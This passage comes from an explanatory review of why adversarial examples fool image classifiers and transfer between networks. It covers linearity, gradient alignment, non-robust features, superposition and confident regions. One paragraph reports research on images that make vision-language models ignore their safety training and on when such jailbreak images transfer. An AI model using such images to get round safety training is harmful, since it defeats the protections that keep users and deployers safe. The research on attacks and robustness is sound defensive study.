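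Goodfellow and colleagues take the RBF network's agreement with the softmax classifier as a sign that the RBF network also has a strong linear component, but resemblances between the digits could produce the same level of agreement without one. The better evidence is that the softmax classifier shares the maxout network's errors 30 percentage points more often than the RBF network does. This means that the maxout network's errors look more like those of a linear model than those of a very nonlinear one.

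Goodfellow and colleagues admit that their hypothesis doesn't explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or even all of those that transfer. They also tested it only on MNIST, where a linear classifier gets more than 90% of digits right, so it plausibly approximates a deep network.

### Counting the shared directions

How broad are these directions? Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tried to count them. Suppose that a step along the gradient changes the label once it has used a fraction $\alpha$ of the budget. If the tangent is accurate, any full-length perturbation whose cosine with the gradient is at least $\alpha$ will also succeed. For a set of perpendicular directions, the squares of these cosines add up to at most 1, so the number of perpendicular directions that succeed is at most

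$$k=\left\lfloor\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right\rfloor$$

up to the number of input dimensions. An attacker whose budget is five times the distance to the boundary has 25 of them. Tramèr and colleagues construct such a set for each image and test every direction on a source network and a target network. The table gives averages for MNIST with an L2 budget of 5.

| Networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random mixtures that fool the target |
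|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 63% |

The random mixtures are perturbations of length 5 drawn from the space that the successful directions span. Most of them still worked, so the errors fill much of that space rather than lying only along separate lines. In a test on Android malware, where a perturbation could change up to ten of 1,000 yes-or-no features, Tramèr and colleagues found 42 independent perturbations on average, of which 22 transferred.

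These counts depend on the budget. By the formula, doubling it would quadruple the number of directions. A length of 5 is a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per pixel, about three times what the L-BFGS attack needed. Even at that size, convolutional networks shared very few directions.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the decision boundaries of two MNIST networks are. Along the source's adversarial direction, the source's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the two boundaries were 0.32 apart. Adversarial training of the target increased the gap to 0.63, which is still much smaller than a perturbation of length 5. The boundaries of different kinds of model were usually close in harmless directions too, such as from one digit towards the nearest digit of another class, but the gaps were much larger along an SVM's adversarial directions. The models seem to have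 learned similar functions overall, and one consequence is that adversarial examples transfer between them.

Another of their experiments separates the exactly linear patch around an image from the network's broader trend. An optimiser can search a single linear region of a ReLU network exactly. For a fully connected network with two hidden layers, this search found adversarial examples for 93% of digits. Only 17% of those examples transferred to a deeper network, compared with 95% for a single gradient step that could cross many regions. When the researchers searched the linear regions of a network with four hidden layers, they found no adversarial examples at all within the same budget. The patch around an image therefore explains little about transfer. (The low rate may have a second cause, since the search accepts any point that changes the label and many such points probably lie just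 over the source's boundary.)

### Attacking without any network

The most direct test of the shared classifier makes the perturbation without using a network. Tramèr and colleagues computed the mean images of the 3s and the 7s, then moved every digit an L2 distance of 4 towards the other class, along the line between the two means. The direction of this line is the weight vector of the nearest-centroid classifier, the simplest linear classifier for the task. The altered digits show at most a faint trace of the other digit, and people can still read them easily.

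| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The shifted digits affected the fully connected network nearly as much as they did the linear model, which strongly supports Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis on this task. Most of the shifted digits did not fool the convolutional network.

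Tramèr and colleagues prove a condition under which the shift must fool a model on some inputs. They split a network into a feature map, which is every layer but the last, and a linear classifier on top. The shift succeeds if the feature map turns it mostly into a shift between the class means in feature space, and if the classifier's weights align well enough with the line between those means. The linear, quadratic and fully connected models met this condition, but the convolutional network didn't.

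They also built a case in which transfer fails. On ordinary 3s and 7s, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. They then gave two pixels at the centre of every image opposite signs in the 3s and matching signs in the 7s. Neither pixel is informative alone, so the linear model ignores them, but their product predicts the class perfectly and the quadratic model relies on it. An ordinary gradient step still fooled the linear model, and changing whether the two signs matched fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation fooled the other model.

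Two models can both be accurate and fragile without sharing adversarial examples. To share them, the models must rely on the same patterns in the images, and a linear model and a deep network can have in common only the patterns that a linear model can detect.

### Gradient alignment

A weaker version of the linear account drops the single reference classifier and asks only that two networks have similar gradients at the same image. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work out what this implies. Let $\hat g$ be the source's gradient and $g$ the target's. An L2 step of length ε along $\hat g$ raises the target's loss, by the tangent approximation, by

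$$\epsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2}=\epsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. A step along the target's own gradient would raise it by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, so the share of the damage that transfers is exactly $\cos\theta$.

For FGSM, the share of the damage that transfers depends on how often the source's and target's gradients have the same sign, with each pixel weighted by the size of the target's gradient there. In the four-pixel example, the target's gradient is $(1,-2,5,0.5)$. If the source's gradient has the opposite sign at the second and fourth pixels, the source's step gains $1-2+5-0.5=3.5$ per unit of budget. The target's own step gains 8.5, so 41% of the damage transfers.

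Demontis and colleagues tested linear and nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks and random forests, on handwritten 8s and 9s, training the source and target models on separate sets of images. Adversarial examples transferred better when the source's gradients aligned more closely with the target's. Examples from simpler, more regularised sources also transferred better, which the researchers attribute to a loss surface that changes less from one training set to the next.

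*Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) describes training networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to make their gradients as close as possible to perpendicular to a reference network's. Adversarial examples transferred less as the gradients became less aligned. This is evidence that alignment contributes to transfer, although the training may also have changed other properties of the networks.

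### Photographs are a harder case

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested the account on ImageNet and concluded that it fails there. They used 100 photographs that three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all labelled correctly. The average cosine between two networks' gradients at the same photograph was only 0.01 to 0.04.

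Perturbations transferred between networks if they were large enough. With a root-mean-square change of 1.2 to 1.6 grey levels, the examples always fooled the network they were made for, but other networks still labelled 84% to 100% of them correctly. At about 23 grey levels, the other networks labelled 5% to 39% correctly, compared with 67% to 86% for images with random noise of the same size.

The gradients that Liu and colleagues describe as orthogonal have cosines of 0.01 to 0.04, which are small but well above the 0.003 or so that is typical of two random directions in 150,528 dimensions. With a cosine of 0.02, a change of 23 grey levels has a component of about 0.46 grey levels along the target's gradient. DeepFool's perturbations for ImageNet networks were roughly a third of a grey level for a picture of medium brightness, so even this faint alignment could be enough to fool some networks.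 At the same cosine, a change of 1.25 grey levels has a component of 0.025, which is almost certainly too small.

This arithmetic uses a linear approximation over a distance where it is often inaccurate, so it shows only that shared gradients could still play a role despite the small cosines. The small cosines do rule out the stronger claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that perturbations are highly aligned with weights that different models have in common.

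When two networks both misclassified a photograph altered to fool VGG-16, they chose the same wrong class 13% to 43% of the time, and pairs of ResNets agreed most often. These rates are far below the 84.6% on MNIST, although chance agreement is also much rarer among 1,000 classes than among ten.

When an attack aimed for a particular wrong class, that label rarely transferred, and another network chose it at most 4% of the time. Liu and colleagues improved on this by attacking four networks together, maximising the target class's average probability across them. A fifth network then chose the target class for 11% to 46% of the images, with changes of about 30 grey levels. An attack that works on several networks at once can rely less on the peculiarities of any one of them.

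On a plane through one photograph in input space, the five networks' boundaries around the correct label lay close together. VGG-16 also had a small region of misclassified images near the original, which the other networks lacked. An optimiser that searches for the nearest error would find such a region, and the resulting adversarial example wouldn't fool the other networks.

Kurakin and colleagues saw something similar between versions of Inception. The multi-step attack that fooled the network it was computed on more than 99% of the time transferred less well than FGSM, which fooled that network least often. Extra steps probably follow curvature specific to one network, while a single step follows a trend that other networks are more likely to share. FGSM does not always transfer better, however. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it transferred somewhat worse than a step along the gradient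 itself.

### Transfer between more recent networks

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers, allowing each pixel to change by up to 16 grey levels. Adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks transferred significantly better than those made on normally trained ones. Publishing a robust network may therefore give attackers a better substitute model.

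A likely reason is that robust networks have steadier gradients, so attacks on them depend less on local curvature in the loss surface. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) also identifies the source network's smoothness and its gradient similarity to the target as the main factors in transfer on CIFAR-10. Training against one-step attacks had the opposite effect in the Inception experiments described earlier. However, *RobustBlack* (2024) notes conflicting results on whether adversarial examples in flatter parts of the loss surface transfer better.

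Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose a reason for transfer that doesn't mention linearity. Networks trained on similar data learn similar maps from inputs to outputs, even if their internal activations look quite different. They prove the point for an extreme case. One network computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its vector of activations, and the other uses transformed activations and weights:

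$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^\top w$$

The matrix $Q$ cancels, so both networks give the same output for every image, and any change to the image affects both equally. But a change $\delta$ made directly to the activations shifts the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation of $H$ activations, the best attack on the first network typically shifts the second's output by $1/\sqrt H$ as much, or about 4% for 512 activations, and is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

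They then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. One perturbation of the pixels, optimised to make 20 images of one class look like another chosen class, worked about as well or slightly less well on networks it wasn't made for. Perturbations of the activations rarely transferred, and the few that did mostly acted on the first layer. The pixel budgets started at 0.25, which is very large for CIFAR-10 unless they had rescaled the pixels. The result is good evidence that networks of one design share a function, but weak evidence about invisible perturbations.

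The same idea may explain why, in two earlier studies, images that made one vision-language model ignore its safety training didn't work on another. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image affects the language model much as a change to its activations would. They got these images to transfer only between models whose internal representations were closely aligned.

Shared functions can also explain the digit experiments, even if those functions aren't linear, because two networks that compute the same function have the same adversarial examples however sharply it curves. For example, the shared perturbation in Vardi and colleagues' theorem about two-layer networks doesn't rely on near-linearity.

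A shared linear classifier is therefore still a reasonable explanation for much of the transfer between simple networks on MNIST, where the difference between two class means is already an effective attack. It is a poor explanation for photographs, because Karpathy's best linear classifier got only 3.0% of ImageNet images right. Whatever accurate networks have in common must be mostly something that a linear classifier can't learn. It may not be unique to neural networks, since *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) finds that neural networks' adversarial examples also fool classifiers built on hand-designed image features. One candidate is a set of faint patterns in the images that predict the label but that people don't notice.

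## Explanations based on what networks learn

For given weights, the linear explanation predicts how far an FGSM step will shift a score, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to changes people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these weights improve accuracy because images contain faint patterns that predict the label. Training for accuracy makes a network use those patterns.

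### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature's usefulness is the average of $y\,f(x)$. Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\text{average of}\ \min_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\,y\,f(x+r)$$

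A *non-robust feature* is useful, but its robust usefulness is negative. An attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

Suppose two classes differ in only two inputs, which are independent and normally distributed within each class. The attacker can change each input by up to 0.2.

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Mean in the two classes | 1 and −1 | 0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.05 |
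| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Robust usefulness | 0.57 | −0.89 |
| Weight in the most accurate classifier | 1 | 40 |

The most accurate classifier is linear and weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. It labels 98.7% of new examples correctly without the attack, but only 8% with it. A classifier that used only the first feature would label 84% correctly without the attack and 79% with it.

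Here, the linear explanation gives the size of the shift, $0.2\times41=8.2$, and the feature account complements it by explaining the weight of 40. The boundary tilts along a direction with little variance, as in boundary tilting, but the tilt improves accuracy on new inputs, so overfitting isn't the cause. Ilyas and colleagues prove theorems about normally distributed classes of this kind, in which fragility comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one that suits the data.

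### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Their main experiment tests whether such features exist in real photographs:

1. Train an ordinary network on the ordinary training images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each image, either at random or by a fixed rule that always sends one class to the same other class.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network choose the target. On CIFAR-10 its L2 length was at most 0.5, or about 2.3 grey levels per input value.
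4. Relabel the image as the target class. To a person, a picture of a dog now has the label "cat".
5. Train a new network on the relabelled images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

A target chosen at random occasionally matches the true class. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

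| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives stronger evidence, despite the lower scores, because a network that learned to recognise the visible dog under this rule would call every dog in the test set a cat. To score 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%, the new network must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unaltered photographs.

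Non-robust features could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks without assuming a shared linear classifier. On this account, networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that flips those features in one network flips them in another. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to perturb images toward a class chosen by a fixed rule, labelled the images with that class, and trained five network designs on them. The better a design then did on the ordinary test set, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of that design.

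Their other experiment removed the fragile patterns from the training data. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, adjusted an unrelated image until its activations in the layer before the scores matched the training image's. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with good accuracy both with and without attacks. The parts of this network were as linear as before, so fragility also depends on the training data. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that linearity is the primary cause.

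### Could visible features explain the result?

Small changes to robust features could also explain the random-target result. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change by only 0.1. Random relabelling makes this feature unrelated to the labels, but the attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards the new label in every image, and a new network could learn from that shift.

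Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect by training a linear classifier on only ten robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the random-target images, and 6.81%, worse than guessing, when trained on the fixed-rule images. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger share of the random-target result than the comparison suggests, though it doesn't explain the fixed-rule result.

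*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) identifies a problem with the definition, which counts a useful robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one as a useful, non-robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the attack would flip only the useless part of such a mixture, so a network trained on images relabelled by a fixed rule would fail on the test set, which their network did not.

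Ilyas and colleagues also answer Eric Wallace's suggestion that the new network merely copies the old one. The experiment works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one can't be copying weights. If it is copying the old network's choice of patterns, and those patterns work on new images, that is what they claimed.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network and no other. The attack lowers the sum of two losses: the target network's loss for the wrong label $t$, and the average loss of ten other networks for the correct label $y$:

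$$J_{\text{target}}(x+r,\,t)+\tfrac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}J_i(x+r,\,y)$$

All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Both the ordinary attack and this one fooled the target network more than 98% of the time. Nakkiran then tested the examples on a freshly trained network and repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them.

| Attack | Also fools a fresh network | Test accuracy after fixed-rule training | Test images labelled by the fixed rule |
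|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last column counts the dogs that the new network classified as cats, and likewise for the other classes. After training on Nakkiran's examples, the new network mostly learned to give the visible objects the wrong labels, and it learned nothing about ordinary images from the perturbations.

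Nakkiran also describes a task in which fragility comes from overfitting. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can solve it and withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But when a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 images until it fitted even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. The half-noise SVMs of Tanay and Griffin also became fragile by fitting labels they couldn't have predicted.

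Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing a network's defects would not be enough to make it robust. They add that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, since networks learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer.

The replication only partly supports another of their claims, that networks trained on fixed-rule images follow the faint patterns more than the visible objects. Nakkiran's L2 figures support it, at 33.2% for the patterns against 27.3% for the objects, but the L∞ figures go the other way, at 23.7% against 40.4%. Whether networks follow the patterns or the objects more seems to depend on the attack.

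Nakkiran's results also limit how much Goodfellow and colleagues can explain by the weights that networks have in common. A network is sensitive enough to directions that don't affect other networks that an attacker can avoid the shared directions entirely and still fool it, changing each pixel value by at most eight grey levels.

### Useful for one kind of training only

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that a pattern can help a classifier without capturing anything important about an image. They built some sets of images that contained only the features of an ordinary network and others that contained only those of a robust one. They trained new networks on each set by several methods, most of which don't use labels, and then fitted a linear classifier to what the networks had learned.

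The table shows each method's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as a share of what the same method achieves with natural images. Contrastive learning trains a network to match altered copies of the same image, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise.

| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Contrastive | 77.5% | 7.4% |
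| Diffusion | 86.1% | 14.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, useful only in the kind of training that produced them. They had extracted both the robust and the non-robust features from networks trained with labels, so the comparison has no obvious bias towards the robust ones. Their conclusion weakens the idea that networks detect something real in photographs that people miss. But shortcuts can still explain why classifiers trained with labels are fragile, and that is enough for the feature account to cover the networks in the early experiments.

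They also retested networks trained on the "robust" images. Under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget, the network trained with labels showed limited robustness, and the others showed hardly any. This weakens the robust-image experiment as evidence that the data alone determine how fragile a network is.

To the extent that it is correct, the feature account completes the dot-product argument by explaining why networks learn the weights they do. It conflicts only with the stronger claim that linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples.

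### Storing more features than dimensions

The way a network stores what it has learned could also make it sensitive to directions that carry no useful information. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, and suggested a link between this arrangement, called superposition, and adversarial examples.

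Suppose a layer stores feature $i$ as a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and the layer's activations are $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$, where $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. Later layers read feature $j$ by taking the dot product with $v_j$:

$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so the sum on the right, called interference, is not always zero. Interference is small on ordinary inputs because they contain few features at a time, but an attacker can activate many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with $v_j$ by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.05, the reading for feature $j$ rises by 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, with overlaps in place of weights.

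A linear network with four inputs, A to D, shows the effect on a label. The correct label names the largest input. The network has only two hidden dimensions, so it stores A and C as opposite directions on one axis and B and D as opposite directions on the other. Its score for A is then A minus C, and its score for B is B minus D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
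| Scores | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| Input after FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Scores after FGSM | 0.44 | 0.46 | −0.44 | −0.46 |

A is still the largest input after the attack, but the network now chooses B. Half of the shift comes from C and D, which are irrelevant to the choice between A and B. With four hidden dimensions, the network could give each input its own axis, so its scores would equal the inputs and the same attack would fail. Both networks are exactly linear, so the difference in robustness comes entirely from the overlaps.

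### Gorton and Lewis's evidence

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a toy network trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them with ReLUs. Such a network stores more features when fewer are present at a time, so they controlled the amount of superposition by training 30 networks on inputs in which, on average, between 10% and 100% of the features were present.

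The attack added a little noise and then took one gradient step, with a length of 10% of the average input's. The damage increased with superposition, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered superposition. Features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones.

(They measure superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of features. Dividing by the number of hidden units instead gives the features per dimension that they describe.)

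The toy network reconstructs numbers and doesn't predict labels, so "damage" here means a larger reconstruction error. Changing how many features are present also changes the inputs that the attack perturbs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make them underestimate the effect.

Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network or measure it directly, so Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a small number of features at a time, and it should do worse when more features overlap. The autoencoders rebuilt the robust networks' activations more accurately, as the superposition account predicts.

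They can't think of another reason for the improvement, but a robust network that ignores faint patterns might have simpler activations, which would be easier to rebuild whatever the angles between its features. The experiment also changes robustness and observes superposition, not the reverse, so it can't show that superposition makes a real network fragile.

They also counted active features in the autoencoders. At the network's last stage, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. They corrected their chart of these counts because a plotting error had exaggerated the difference. The increase for PGD is consistent with an attack that works through many interfering features. But FGSM hardly changed the count, and it also fools most undefended networks, so an attack may not need to activate more features to succeed.

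### Which directions are sensitive

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper they first released in October 2025, accept that linearity makes gradient attacks possible. They argue that the arrangement of features decides which directions are sensitive. Their toy task is a larger version of the four-input example, and their main toy network is also exactly linear. If $W_e$ maps the inputs to the hidden layer and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the weights for the two classes, the L2 change that most favours class $k$ over class $j$ is proportional to

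$$W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$$

The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula. This close match is unsurprising, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD should follow that gradient closely in a linear network.

In a more telling test, Stevinson and colleagues removed the superposition by giving the hidden layer as many dimensions as there were classes, and found no adversarial example in 1,000 attempts. Linearity alone isn't enough to produce adversarial examples, as Tanay and Griffin had already shown with black and white half-images.

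Transfer depended on whether separately trained networks arranged their features alike. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often classes were active together in the training inputs, which constrains the arrangement:

| Correlation between inputs | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Between pairs of classes | 33% |
| Across all classes | 98% |

The arrangements need to match only up to a rotation, for the same reason as in Gupta and colleagues' proof. The 5% case may also explain Nakkiran's examples, which might exploit overlaps peculiar to one network, though none of these researchers tested that.

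For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer and tested whether the overlaps between class weights predicted an attack's effect on the classes it wasn't targeting. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

With two dimensions, all ten scores depend on two numbers, so moving from "truck" to "car" necessarily shifts the other scores in a pattern set by the weights. The two-dimensional network also classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. In the ten-dimensional network, which is closer to what people use, the overlaps between classes predicted little about the attack. Other features in earlier layers might still interfere, but the experiment doesn't measure them.

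Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and increased the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities. Tanay and Griffin found the reverse for SVMs and LeNet, where stronger weight decay moved the boundary away from the images. The correlation measures an attack's side effects, so it can't show which effect is larger.

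Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and that it refines the linear explanation. Their toy network supports the second claim, because FGSM works on it for the reason Goodfellow and colleagues gave. It is still unknown how much of a large image network's fragility comes from superposition.

### How much of image space a network claims

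Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class, with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform noise and follow the gradient that raises the class's probability until it passes 0.9.

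They measure the size of the sample by its participation ratio. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the variances along the sample's principal directions, the ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

This measure equals $n$ if the sample varies equally in all $n$ directions, and 1 if it varies in only one. The table compares the confident regions of undefended networks with real images of the same kind. CLIP matches images to descriptions and has no fixed list of classes, so its confident region contains the images that closely match a description.

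| Network | Input values | Confident region | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 dimensions for real CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the network's region. CLIP's region for a string of random letters was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

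Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region this large passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to enter it. They support this with a formula for ellipsoids. In CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional space, the average squared distance from a random point to an ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072.

That is still a distance of 7. The longest perturbation within the usual budget of 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.7, so high dimension alone doesn't bring the ellipsoid within an attacker's reach.

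The stronger evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. More robust networks had smaller regions, with the participation ratio falling to about 250 in the most robust ones. The squared distance from noise to the region rose from near zero to about 600. Nearly all the sampled images looked like noise, except for some from the smallest regions of the most robust networks. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, images from three regions with participation ratios of 80 to 140 were recognisable as a deer, a dog and a horse.

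The dimension and the distance aren't independent measurements, however. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072. If a network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change to the noise, the sample is still almost pure noise, and its ratio must be close to 3,072. A high ratio may therefore reflect little more than the short distance.

Another weakness of the comparison with real images is that Salvatore and colleagues measured only cat photographs, not all the images that people would confidently call cats. The second set is larger because people still see a cat when faint noise is added to a photograph of one, and the noise can point in any direction.

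*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of the same kind, found a different trend. It cut through image space with random flat slices and searched each slice for an image that the network confidently assigned to a given class. Slices with few dimensions were enough to find one, which implies that the confident regions had more than 3,000 dimensions on CIFAR-10. Networks that were more accurate, or more robust to corrupted images, had regions with more dimensions. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they measure dimension differently and a network that resists corruption may not resist an attacker. But they show that a region with fewer dimensions isn't a sign of robustness in general.

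### Noise, half-spaces and the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues had already used confident classifications of noise as part of their case for linearity. Their maxout network confidently classified 98.35% of noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 confidently classified 93.4% of noise images.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a one-step version of the sampling method, which adds a small multiple of a class's gradient to a noise image. On CIFAR-10, the network classified the resulting image as the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average. The method always worked for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes. They also trained a maxout network to make no errors on plain noise, but an FGSM step from the noise still produced confident wrong answers.

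A linear classifier would behave similarly. With two classes, it gives one of them a probability above 0.9 wherever its score exceeds $\ln 9\approx2.2$. This region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, and it has as many dimensions as the input. Salvatore and colleagues' sampling would move each noise image along the same weight vector until it reached the threshold. This would remove variation along only one direction, so the participation ratio would be about $n-1$, ignoring clipping. Fort and colleagues' slices would give the same result, since almost every straight line enters a half-space.

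The confident regions of undefended networks fill almost every dimension, as those of a nearly linear network should, so this finding doesn't favor either account. Salvatore and colleagues object that the linear explanation struggles to account for the advantage of multi-step attacks, which is a separate matter from dimension.

The half-space also shows that high dimension doesn't make a classifier fragile. Tanay and Griffin's two SVMs for half-noise images both have half-spaces in 10,000 dimensions as their regions, but their average distances to the boundary were 34 and 1.6. The direction of the weights determines how far away the region is.

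No linear classifier could have a participation ratio near 250, so the robust networks must be strongly nonlinear somewhere between noise and photographs. Within the perturbation budget, though, they stay closer to their tangents than ordinary networks do. Both can be true because the distances are so different. On CIFAR-10, the path from noise to a robust network's confident region is about 24 long, some 14 times the longest perturbation the budget allows. A network can be nearly linear within the budget and still make confident predictions only in a limited region, much as the RBF network did when it made no confident predictions on noise.
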